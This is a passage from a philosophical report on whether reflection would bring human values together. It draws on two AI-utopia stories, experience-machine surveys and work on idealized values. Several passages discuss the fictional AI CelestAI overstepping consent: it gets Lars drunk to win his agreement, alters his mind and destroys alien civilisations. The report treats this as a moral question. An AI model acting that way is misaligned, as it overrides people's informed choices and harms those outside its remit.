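Idealization could answer one part of this question, which is whether Lars would have agreed if he had been sober and had understood the offer. Yudkowsky asks the same question about Fred and the two boxes. If Lars would have said yes, then getting him drunk was a dishonest way to give him what he would have wanted anyway, and some objectors might be satisfied. Others would say that CelestAI still wronged him, because it had no right to decide for him. The two sides could still disagree even if both knew everything about Lars.

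The dialogue's author thinks B's trouble is that his preferences conflict. He signed up for the upload, but now he wants to live, and his copy wants the resources he is using. The author expects people who accept the sacrifice of B to think that *Friendship is Optimal* ends well too, even if they dislike how it gets there. A friend of the author's held this view and said they would not want to go on living in the real world after an upload, because that would waste resources. Readers' views of the AI's methods therefore depend partly on whether they think the copy is B, in which case the AI is holding him to a bargain that benefits him, or someone else, in which case it is killing him for the sake of a stranger.

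### Companions and aliens

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay that calls *Friendship is Optimal* "quasi-utopian", describes the ponies that CelestAI creates as full people with moral worth comparable to the humans'. They exist only to be the perfect cast for the life of the person at the centre of their world, and CelestAI designed them to be happy with this. TV Tropes' page of afterthoughts adds that some amount to sex slaves. It also cites Iceman's own observation that for a rapist or a serial killer, CelestAI would design ponies who make perfect victims, some of whom would enjoy it.

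Readers who know all this, including how the ponies feel, can still disagree about whether it is wrong to create a person for someone else's use if that person will love the life. Their disagreement could easily persist under idealization. It is much like the one Brandt found over the Hopi children's birds, except that the birds suffered.

The aliens are different because many readers may not think about them. They die offstage, near the end of a long story about people the reader has come to know. The Goodreads reviewer who insisted that the story is a utopia did remember them. Some enthusiasts would probably change their verdict if they had to keep the destroyed civilisations in mind.

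Others might not, without being biased in the philosophers' sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats people as impartial, roughly, if they are willing to apply their judgments to anyone in a relevantly similar position. A reader could hold that every species may put its own members first, and accept that an alien AI would have been entitled to turn Earth into hardware. Few people would welcome that conclusion, but it is consistent. Idealization should correct the readers who forgot the aliens, but it's much less clear how it would affect those who remember them and don't mind.

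### Purpose when there is nothing left to do

Caroline tells Prime Intellect that a person needs something to fight or work for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia*, a book about how people could live if technology had solved every other problem. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander says Bostrom offers a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating.

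Bostrom thinks people in such a world need not feel bored or find their lives empty. Machines could stimulate their brains to produce bliss and a sense of deep meaning. He suggests that people who consider this cheating spend their time appreciating art and science, with minds improved for the purpose. They might eventually exhaust the great works, but other pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated. He thinks the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

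People who want excitement and a chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest. A machine that could put them on the summit in an instant needn't spoil the climb, just as the option of hiring a helicopter doesn't spoil it for climbers today. People who need to make a difference to somebody could have that person pledge to be sad unless they climb the mountain, though Alexander finds this idea a little gimmicky. For people who would reject any purpose invented to keep them busy, Bostrom can suggest only things that nobody else can do on their behalf, such as taking part in a religious ritual or carrying out a dead grandmother's last request.

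Alexander doubts that all of this would work. Weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would be able to lift after a year, people could compete only over who followed the programme most faithfully. Religion might not survive either if superhuman minds worked out which one was true, since going to church would then be a routine obligation.

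He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, "utopia-free zones" where no machine will rescue anyone and the dead stay dead. The First Law would not let Prime Intellect permit such a zone, and even the Death Jockeys can't die permanently. So Caroline may object less to abundance than to a machine that won't let anyone refuse its protection, and a reader who sides with her might accept a version of Cyberspace that people could leave. CelestAI is more flexible. When David arrives in Equestria, he has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values earning the skill.

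Part of the argument about purpose is over what would happen to people with nothing left to do. Williams expects them to run out of ways to change, Bostrom thinks many would be fine, and people with full information would know who was right. Alexander is not sure he could write a story about people in a deep utopia whose lives would look happy and meaningful from the outside. If nobody can, readers may recoil from fictional utopias because a good life without problems makes a poor story.

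Some people want their satisfaction to be about something real, and no prediction will settle whether they are right to want that. Alexander describes the worry that people in utopia would feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible". Hanna, who has also uploaded, may be in this position. TV Tropes' page of afterthoughts says that by the end, one of the things she values most is not having made a terrible mistake, and it hints that CelestAI can satisfy that value like any other. Hanna is fine if a good life is a matter of how it feels, but for readers who care whether she did make a terrible mistake, her peace of mind makes things worse. Of the readers' disagreements, this one looks the most likely to survive idealization.

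### What CelestAI does not tailor

CelestAI builds each shard of Equestria around the person who lives there, so a reader who wants adventure and a reader who wants tea and a quiet library could both have what they want. Readers' preferences for different kinds of life should therefore contribute little to their disagreement over Equestria.

CelestAI tailors the shards, but some conditions are the same for everyone. Everybody has to upload and become a pony, one machine runs everything, and the rest of the universe becomes hardware. Most of the objections are to these shared conditions. The Goodreads reviewer inkoguto, for instance, didn't object to life in the shards, but did object to forcing everyone into them.

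More choice would not solve this problem. Alexander imagines an archipelago of utopias with different levels of difficulty, which people could move between. He then asks what should happen to someone who enters a utopia-free zone, falls into a crevasse and screams that they have changed their mind. Somebody has to decide whether to allow zones without rescue, and that decision applies to everyone who might want to enter one or forbid them. Tailoring can settle personal preferences, such as the pizza toppings in Arbital's example. The remaining disagreements are about rules that people have to share, which would be hardest to leave to individuals under CEV.

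### How much a split verdict should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone initially thinks convergence and lasting divergence are equally likely, then learns that readers are split over Equestria. How much this should change their view depends on how likely a split was in each case.

Readers would probably have split even if everyone's idealized values agree. They differ about uploading, the text and the baseline, and the framing of a question can change their answers. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect a split. He describes trying to invent a better world in which he would be out of place, as Benjamin Franklin would be in ours. If good futures are generally like that, some readers will recoil from a world they would approve of after enough thought. A reasonable guess for the probability of a split is 0.8 if idealized values converge and perhaps 0.95 if they never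 do. The second figure is below 1 because people whose values would diverge on reflection might still share a gut reaction. Both figures are only meant to illustrate the calculation.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of lasting divergence after learning of the split is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The split among readers raises the estimate for divergence only slightly, from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Agreement would have been much stronger evidence. The probability that nearly all readers give the same verdict is 0.2 under convergence and 0.05 under divergence, so that result would have lowered the estimate for divergence to 20 percent.

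Now suppose that the readers already agree about the facts, including whether an upload survives, and about what happens in the text and what baseline to use. If their idealized values converge, a split among them should be much less common, say 0.2. It would still be possible, because some readers might be biased or might never have examined their intuitions. Under lasting divergence it should remain likely, say 0.8. The same calculation gives

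(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

A split that survived this much agreement would raise the estimate for lasting divergence to 80 percent. That figure replaces the 54 percent rather than adding to it, because the people who still disagree were also part of the original split. Both estimates depend on the starting point. Someone who first gave lasting divergence a 20 percent chance would move to about 23 percent after the ordinary split and to 50 percent after the one that survived.

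So far there is only the ordinary split. The LessWrong exchange about the word "utopia" comes a little closer to a split between readers who agree on everything else. Its two participants set the word aside and still disagreed about the ending, but they hadn't settled whether a copy of a person is the same person. The study of Chinese and American students suggests a better test. Researchers could ask readers of *Friendship is Optimal* whether David survives his upload, whether Butterscotch has a mind and what happens to the aliens. They could then ask whether Equestria is better or worse than the present world, and look for a split among readers who answered the earlier questions the same way.

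## Experiments on choosing a simulated life

Nobody seems to have run that test on readers of either story. The closest controlled evidence comes from surveys that several researchers have based on the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and has any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they believe it is really happening. In his 1989 version, the person has to enter for life. Friendly aliens supply machines to anyone who wants one, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

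His target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism is true, life in the machine would be very good for that person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that widespread refusal would not directly refute hedonism, because most people can want something that isn't good for them. The stronger argument is that many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. Ethics textbooks came to treat this argument as decisive.

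The question for this report is whether people have the final value Nozick thought they had. He gave other reasons for refusing. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes his second reason, that people want to be a certain sort of person and that someone in a tank is "an indeterminate blob" who is neither courageous nor kind.

Neither story's world is much like the tank. David knows he is in Equestria, has to work to learn magic, and has companions with minds of their own. The people of Cyberspace also know where they are and can meet each other. Someone could therefore refuse Nozick's machine and accept either world without contradicting themselves. The experiments also concern only what is best for the person choosing, so they can't explain disagreements about CelestAI's treatment of aliens or its methods of persuasion.

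### Starting inside the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave the life they know. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, undergraduates with no background in philosophy imagined a stranger coming to the door and telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program. They then decided whether to unplug.

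Of the students who were told nothing about their real life, 54 percent chose to leave the machine and return to it. Of those told that they were really in a maximum security prison, 13 percent chose to return. Of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only 50 percent did.

De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes the classic demonstration, in which people choosing between investments were more likely to pick an option if the experimenters presented it as the current arrangement. In De Brigard's experiment, the machine was the current arrangement. In another version, he added that life outside was nothing like the life the students had known. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*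 (Weijers, 2013) gives a figure of 59 percent for this version, evidently the share who stayed in the machine. Without that detail, 46 percent had stayed.

Each group had only 24 students, so these percentages are very imprecise. A result of 54 percent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 72 percent, and it differs from the 50 percent who chose Monaco by a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 percent, as if it were the share of people who prefer reality once they imagine starting in the machine, but those students were choosing between the machine and prison. The group who knew nothing about their real life is a better guide, and it split almost evenly.

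Basil Smith also criticised the study in 2011, arguing that people who left the machine would lose their relationships and that it isn't irrational to want to keep them. Smith asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question and got a figure of 71 percent, compared with De Brigard's 59. Weijers thinks much of the difference may come from Smith's greater emphasis on having to start a new life. De Brigard still defends his explanation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds aversion to risk as another possible cause and points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment.

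### Removing the biases

Reversing the choice doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias then favours staying in the machine. Dan Weijers, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, tried to write a version that favoured neither option. In August 2012 he gave seven scenarios to four classes of first-year philosophy and marketing students, and each student answered only one.

In Nozick's original scenario, 66 of 79 students (84 percent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that it would break down. Excluding all of these refusals but keeping every acceptance leaves about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances. The refusal rate is then still 77 percent, so misunderstanding the machine can't account for most of the resistance to it.

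Weijers's least biased scenario is about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He has to spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anybody else and assuming that the machine works perfectly. This time, 54.5 percent chose the machine. (Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives the sample as 82 people, but a note by Weijers puts it at 77, which fits the percentage better.)

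*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that acceptance of the machine rose at each of the three steps from Nozick's scenario to this one. Removing irrelevant features of the original raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, having participants choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12.

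The second step is the hardest to justify, because if the machine is best for a stranger, it is unclear why it would be worse for the person answering. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. It also presents evidence that philosophers are subject to such biases too.

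In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that provides the pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that acceptance rose from 29 percent for the machine to 53 percent for the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, but it also leaves people in the real world, perceiving it as before. Somebody who values contact with reality could still take the pill, so the result doesn't show that people who rejected the machine were reacting only to the technology.

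Boris's choice has a similar problem, because his life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone can think reality matters and still advise him to give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the scenario, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

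The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study severely flawed because participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would think. Rowland points out that participants had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. That is a good reply, but because Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality, even a slight preference for it would be enough to decide someone's answer. The study is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

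Weijers later tested how much the answers depend on other people. In a study he reported in 2018, 42 percent of 140 Americans recruited online said they would accept a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet only simulated people. A second group of 101 read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In this group, 68 percent said they would accept.

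As people leave for Equestria, the Earth of *Friendship is Optimal* changes in much the same way. Each departure gives those who remain another reason to go, even if they think no better of life as a pony than before. CelestAI can also offer the company of friends who have already uploaded (or of their copies, for readers who think uploading kills), which Weijers's machine can't. A person who agrees late may mainly be escaping an empty town, so the number of people who eventually upload is a poor measure of how many think Equestria is the better world.

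Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, imagines an extreme case in which every other human is gone, and asks whether the survivor would stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates their old relationships. He expects people to choose the machine, but this is only a thought experiment, and he has no survey results for it. The last man on Earth in Iceman's story faces nearly the same choice and refuses.

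### Would someone born in Equestria leave?

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent should consider whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is about right. They may have a good reason, for example that any change would be risky. But if they can't find one, they should suspect that they prefer the present level only because they are used to it.

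The test works on anything that can increase or decrease. Prime Intellect gives people maximum protection from injury and death, and Caroline thinks this ruins their lives. Under the test, a reader who agrees with her also considers whether people would be better off with less protection than they have now, perhaps with no hospitals. Most would presumably say no. They could argue that life needs some danger but not too much. That doesn't explain why the right amount is the one they grew up with, when medicine has changed the amount of danger so much over the past two centuries. This problem doesn't arise for Caroline, who ends up raising children in a wilderness without medicine.

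One could apply the test to Equestria by asking how closely a person's surroundings should fit what they value. Readers who think the shards fit too closely would probably not want their present friends and jobs to suit them less. But the test doesn't affect objections to destroying the aliens or getting Lars drunk, because those objections aren't about having too much or too little of something.

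The EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes Bostrom and Ord's test from another approach, which is to treat the proposed change as the status quo and see whether people would still object to it. De Brigard did this by asking students to imagine they were already in a machine. For *Friendship is Optimal*, this would mean imagining someone born in Equestria who could leave for Earth.

Butterscotch comes close to being such a person. To leave Equestria, she would have to give up David and her body and live among strangers on a planet where people age and die. She would almost certainly refuse. But CelestAI designed her to be happy where she is, so her refusal would show little about whether Equestria is good. Humans are also attached to the world that shaped them, although nobody designed them to stay in it.

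A better version would have readers imagine growing up in Equestria with the values they have now. De Brigard's results suggest that many, perhaps around half, would stay. Some of them would also refuse to upload if they started on Earth. Those readers choose whichever world they are already in, so they can't be ranking Equestria against Earth. They may be biased or, as Smith argued, may reasonably want to keep the people they love.

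Caroline's position is different because she has lived in both worlds. By the time she confronts Lawrence, she has spent more than four-fifths of her life in Cyberspace, so status quo bias should make her want to stay. She can't be longing for an easier life either, since her last experience of the old world was dying of cancer. If anything distorts her judgment, it is more likely loyalty to her first life, or anger at a machine that rescued her without asking.

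Her choice is still weak evidence, because Williams invented it. She also makes it for billions of people who had lived in Cyberspace just as long, many of whom might have wanted to stay. Her children have only ever known the empty Earth. If someone offered to take them to Cyberspace, they might well refuse for the same reasons as Butterscotch, which wouldn't prove that the wilderness was better.

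### The same words, different answers

Acceptance of the machine was 16 percent in Nozick's scenario and 54.5 percent in the one about Boris. If the groups were alike, at least 38 people in every hundred would have answered the two scenarios differently. Some of them could still be consistent, because Boris's scenario adds facts, including how much happier he is in the machine. The 12-point difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for a stranger is better evidence that answers depend on how the question is asked.

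Readers' disagreement over Equestria is probably unstable in the same way. Some readers would change their verdict if they imagined growing up there, or advising a stranger on whether to go. A verdict that changes so easily is a poor guide to a person's final values, and an even worse guide to what those values would be after idealization.

But framing can't explain why people who read the same words disagree. Sixteen percent of the students who read Nozick's original scenario accepted the machine, and half of De Brigard's Monaco group stayed in it. Even after Weijers had removed every bias he could identify, 45.5 percent chose reality for Boris. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or misreading, and people also fill in missing details differently. The rest could come from differences in their lives or values.

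Weijers's 2018 survey gives some support to the first possibility. People were more likely to accept the machine if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week. It makes sense for someone whose life is going badly to find the machine more attractive, and a happier person with the same values might agree that the machine would be right for that person. Their disagreement would then come from their circumstances rather than their values.

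The evidence linking personal traits to people's answers is thin. Weijers tested many traits and warned that he had not yet corrected for this, so some of the links may be due to chance. Neither interest in virtual reality nor depression clearly predicted people's answers in the scenario where their friends and family had entered machines too.

Rowland's result suggests a limited difference in values. Nine in ten people chose reality when Boris would lose nothing by it, but Weijers's students divided almost evenly when he would lose a lot of happiness. Most people may therefore agree that both happiness and reality matter, but disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

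Suppose two people agree on every fact about Boris, but one would give up a tenth of Boris's happiness to keep him in reality and the other would give up half. Neither has made an obvious mistake. The experiments can't show whether more thought would bring their answers closer together, because the participants answered only once.

### A novel or a paragraph

A story gives its readers more information than a short scenario does. Nozick's original scenario doesn't make clear whether the experience of existing relationships can continue inside the machine, and Weijers's results suggest that this matters a great deal. Readers of *Friendship is Optimal* see friends visit each other's shards, and they have no reason to worry that the system will break down. They also spend hours with the idea, whereas a student filling in a form at the end of a lecture may think about it for only a minute.

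A story's extra detail makes it harder to know what readers are responding to. Ogasawara, in *経験機械と三つの仮想世界* ("The experience machine and three virtual worlds"), compares Nozick's machine with Hollywood films such as *The Matrix*. He accepts that most fiction can only be a badly made thought experiment, because its complexity and ambiguity distract from the question. But he thinks people often discover what they should ask only after finishing a story or telling it many times. On this view, a story is better than an experiment for finding out what might be wrong with Equestria, though not for measuring how many people mind.

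An author can also push readers towards a verdict. A reader who likes Caroline, for example, may adopt her opinion of Cyberspace. Researchers could measure this by giving some people Caroline's version and others a contented resident's account of the same events. Short scenarios can sway readers too. Weijers's students read that the machine offers an "unpredictable rollercoaster ride of remarkable experiences", and Rowland's participants read that it is "extraordinarily safe".

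More time to think may not make people's answers much more consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr found that philosophers, despite their years of training, were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine. Spending a few evenings with a novel may not help much either.

Another limitation of both novels and scenarios is that nobody has to live with their answer. *What we say and what we do* describes an experiment in which people could keep money by letting someone else receive electric shocks. They kept more when the money and shocks were real than when the choice was hypothetical. Smith similarly objected to every survey about the experience machine, arguing that people filling in a form can't put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy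 replies that a calm answer may be a better guide to what is valuable than one given in fear or excitement. That is a fair defence of using surveys to study values, but it gives no reason to expect the people who condemn Equestria on Goodreads to turn down a real offer from CelestAI.

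## Arguments over whether reflection would bring values together

Philosophers have to argue indirectly about whether readers who call Equestria paradise and readers who call it horror would agree after long, fully informed reflection, because nobody has observed such reflection. Their arguments draw on how human minds work, how past moral disputes ended, and what it means to idealize a person.

### The case for convergence

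People often asked Yudkowsky how the AI in his proposal would force everybody's wishes to agree. He replied that it wouldn't force anything, but that many wishes that clash now would no longer do so after idealization. People who disagree may have guessed differently about a simple fact, or found poor solutions to a problem that would look easy after more thought. They may also be acting on impulses that would count for less if they were more like the people they wish they were.

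He also thinks kind wishes combine more easily than hostile ones. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This argument works better for disputes about whose side to take than for the dispute about Equestria, because two people who love all of humanity can still disagree about whether uploading everyone would be kind.

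Yudkowsky argues that people share an emotional psychology so completely that they forget it is there. He describes it as hundreds of separate drives. People who argue about morality notice only the small part they disagree on. A reader who finds Equestria lonely and a reader who finds it full of friends both want friendship, and neither has to explain why.

Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to assume that people had "grown up farther together", including under the social pressures that make people nicer. The two readers would hear each other's arguments for years and learn what the other was afraid of. This should bring them closer, though some of the agreement might come from one side being more popular or more persuasive.

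Yudkowsky does not assume that reflection would bring people's values together. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and he accepts that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent.

The philosopher Michael Smith made a stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that saying someone has a reason to do something means that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. Such people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they have made their desires coherent. A person's tastes can count as part of the circumstances, so Smith could allow that a pony-lover has reason to enter Equestria and a pony-hater has reason to stay out. But fully rational people would have to agree about both cases. If they wouldn't, nobody has a reason of this kind to enter or to stay out.

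A definition can't make people agree, so Smith needed evidence that they would. He pointed out that disputes over slavery, women's rights and democracy once seemed as hard to resolve as any today, and that moral argument helped resolve them.

The way people treat reflection also gives some support to convergence. Someone who changes their mind about a moral question after long thought can often explain why in terms that would have persuaded their earlier self. People also tend to give weight to the opinion of a thoughtful person who has considered a question for longer than they have, which would make little sense if reflection changed each person's values arbitrarily. But most people test this only on others from similar or closely connected cultures, where shared upbringing could produce the same effect.

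Anyone who believes in convergence should expect readers to split over Equestria now, because those readers still disagree about uploading and the baseline and have spent only a few evenings on a question that might take centuries to answer. Yudkowsky's point that a better world can repel people from an earlier one applies to moral change too. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

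Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an idealized wish to the person who supposedly has it. At medium distance, the person would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious in hindsight. If the right verdict on Equestria is at medium distance, it isn't surprising that today's readers disagree. But this explanation would fit unanimous horror just as well. It also doesn't show which readers are in the position of the abolitionists, so the enthusiasts could be the ones who need the education.

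### What past agreement shows

Smith's historical examples are important to the case for convergence because they involve real people changing their minds. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, disputes what such examples show. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely, even if nothing else goes wrong, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and then be motivated to act on it.

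MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved. But people today judge that history by values they got from it, so it is bound to look like progress. The trend may also have had causes unrelated to better reasoning. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

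Pressure to conform can produce agreement too. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

What counts as progress also depends on who is judging. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness, would see the fall in family size as an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Most people would find it strange to count this against the twentieth century, though a total utilitarian might be just as puzzled by their indifference.

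Much past progress also came from oppressed groups who spoke up for themselves. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do this, and a digital mind designed never to complain wouldn't. The ponies CelestAI makes to suit one person's life are in that position, so if it is wrong to create them for that purpose, nobody in Equestria is likely to campaign against it.

Present agreement is no more reliable a guide to whether values would converge, because much of it concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants people to have as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants as many of their desires as possible to come true will both build hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two have to decide what the health and wealth are for. The person who cares about pleasure may then favour a uniform bliss in which people have hardly any desires left to satisfy.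 Both stories are mainly about what happens after the machine has dealt with illness and poverty, so readers' verdicts on them are more direct evidence of whether people want the same ends than support for hospitals would be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people who have barely begun to reflect to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Someone who believes in convergence can reply that reflection may be more like climbing a hill, where people who start on different sides get closer as they go up. They can also reply that arguments moved many opponents of slavery who had nothing to gain from abolition. Neither reply proves that reflection would lead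 everyone to the same values.

### Conflicts that knowledge may not remove

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason to expect some disagreement to remain even after people had corrected all their mistakes. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that people pursue many ends, which cannot all be realised together, even in principle. More liberty for some may mean less equality for others, and there is no common unit for weighing one against the other. Berlin's position is a form of value pluralism, the view that there are several final values and no single correct way to rank them.

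A pluralist could argue that two readers who know everything about Equestria, and who both value happiness and self-government, might still disagree without either having overlooked anything. One might accept CelestAI's management because the happiness is so great, while the other would give up a lot of happiness to live in a society that people run for themselves. The experience machine surveys suggested the same kind of disagreement over happiness and reality.

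The best reply uses another part of Berlin's view, that there is a limited range of human values, which people from very different cultures can recognise in one another even when they rank them differently. Idealized people might therefore agree on which things matter and reject many of the same worlds, such as one in which a plague has fixed every face in a smile. They might also come to see several rankings as reasonable and accept any of them. That acceptance is doubtful, because a person can admit that a rival ranking is reasonable and still care a great deal about which one governs the world they live in.

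The philosopher Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from the values they start with, once they are consistent and know the facts. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses imaginary people who are perfectly coherent and very strange, such as someone who does not care at all about pain that will happen on a future Tuesday. Street argues that if this person really is coherent, they have made no mistake. No amount of further reflection would then change their values, because they have no error to correct.

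A defender of convergence can accept all of this. Humans share an evolutionary history, so their values may start out similar enough to end up similar after reflection, even if an alien's would end up different. Street stresses how unlike us her coherent eccentrics would have to be. Human convergence is then a prediction about human psychology, and one could accept it without believing in any moral truth that binds all rational beings.

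But people with similar starting points can still want incompatible things. Evolution has given most parents a strong concern for their own children, so two parents with identical psychology will want different children to get the last place in a lifeboat. The philosopher Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism* that complete egoists conflict for the same reason, since each wants things for themselves. Unless partiality fades with reflection, or people get so much for themselves and their families that they stop wanting more, people with similar values will still conflict.

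### Whether each person has one set of idealized values

Two people can agree after idealization only if there is some fact about what each of them would then want. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned whether there is such a fact. Both were criticising the idea that a life is good for a person if they would choose it with full information.

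Reflection is difficult partly because a description may not convey what a life is like to live. A reader might want to judge the life of a pony who has never heard of Earth. To know that life from the inside, the reader would have to know nothing of Earth, but to compare it with a human life, they would have to know both. They could live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the reaction of someone who suddenly remembered ten thousand lives might be poor evidence of the value of any of them. Rosati also doubted that the person who finished such an education would have any special authority over the one who began it.

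Carlsmith develops this worry in *On the limits of idealized values*. He contrasts humans with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular part of its program. The robot's builders could make it much better informed and check that the goal had stayed the same. Humans have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, with no such place to check. The process of idealizing these is supposed to determine what humans value, so nobody can test it by seeing whether it preserved the right answer.

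One of his examples would fit in Cyberspace. In it, people who spend time in a machine that induces bliss usually come to regard that time as the highest good. Should a person's idealization include time in the machine? Leaving it out withholds an experience that might be relevant, but including it might amount to getting the person addicted. Caroline would call the machine a black hole, and those inside might answer that she has never tried it. A reader's idealized verdict on Cyberspace could depend entirely on whether the process includes time there.

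Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the procedure and finds problems with each. Giving a person full information may be less neutral than it sounds, because taking it all in might require a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself preferring intricate patterns of light to a field of happy puppies, for reasons he could never understand. People could choose how to be idealized, but they may be torn or choose badly. Letting their idealized selves choose is circular, like holding a vote under the best voting system to find out which voting system is best. The resulting person's approval of the procedure isn't enough either, since somebody brainwashed into loving paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing. For the same reason, Lars's contentment with his altered brain isn't enough to justify the alteration.

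Reflection can also stop in the wrong place. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post on LessWrong, describes someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two values is hard, and dropping one is much easier. The person's morality is then consistent, and they have no reason to recover the value they dropped. If many people dropped the same value, they would converge, but all of them would be worse off by their original standards. Agreement after reflection is therefore weaker evidence of success than it first appears.

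A commenter on the post doubts that human values have an end point, because societies have always changed their values as circumstances changed. It might make more sense to ask what kind of change people would approve of than where that change should end.

Carlsmith considers the reply "maybe it converges, though?", the idea that most sensible procedures might lead a given person to roughly the same place. Even if they don't, he thinks the results may share patterns. For example, few of anyone's possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. A person might also reasonably trust nearly any of those selves over their present one. Vagueness is often harmless too, since some men are bald even though nobody knows exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald.

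This seems a good answer to the charge that idealization means nothing. It is less reassuring about Equestria, where a reader's verdict could depend on how much they value pleasure, familiarity and contact with reality. Different procedures would probably treat these values differently.

### A best friend with unlimited power

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. An AI that shared nearly all of it but lacked one part might still create a future worth almost nothing. An AI that didn't mind repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everybody into experience machines.

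The usual explanation for such failures is "extremal Goodhart". Two standards can give the same results in ordinary cases but different results when something searches an enormous range of possibilities for the highest score on one of them. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with the San Francisco area's train lines, which follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland before one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. But Alexander suggests that with unlimited power, utilitarians might fill the universe with drugged rats, while believers might have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

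Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to AIs. Some of his friends would be content with repeated bliss or experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky presents as failures. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a machine that wants paperclips. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often read the same blogs as classical utilitarians and reason in the same style, but their ideal universe may be empty, while the classical utilitarians' is full of bliss.

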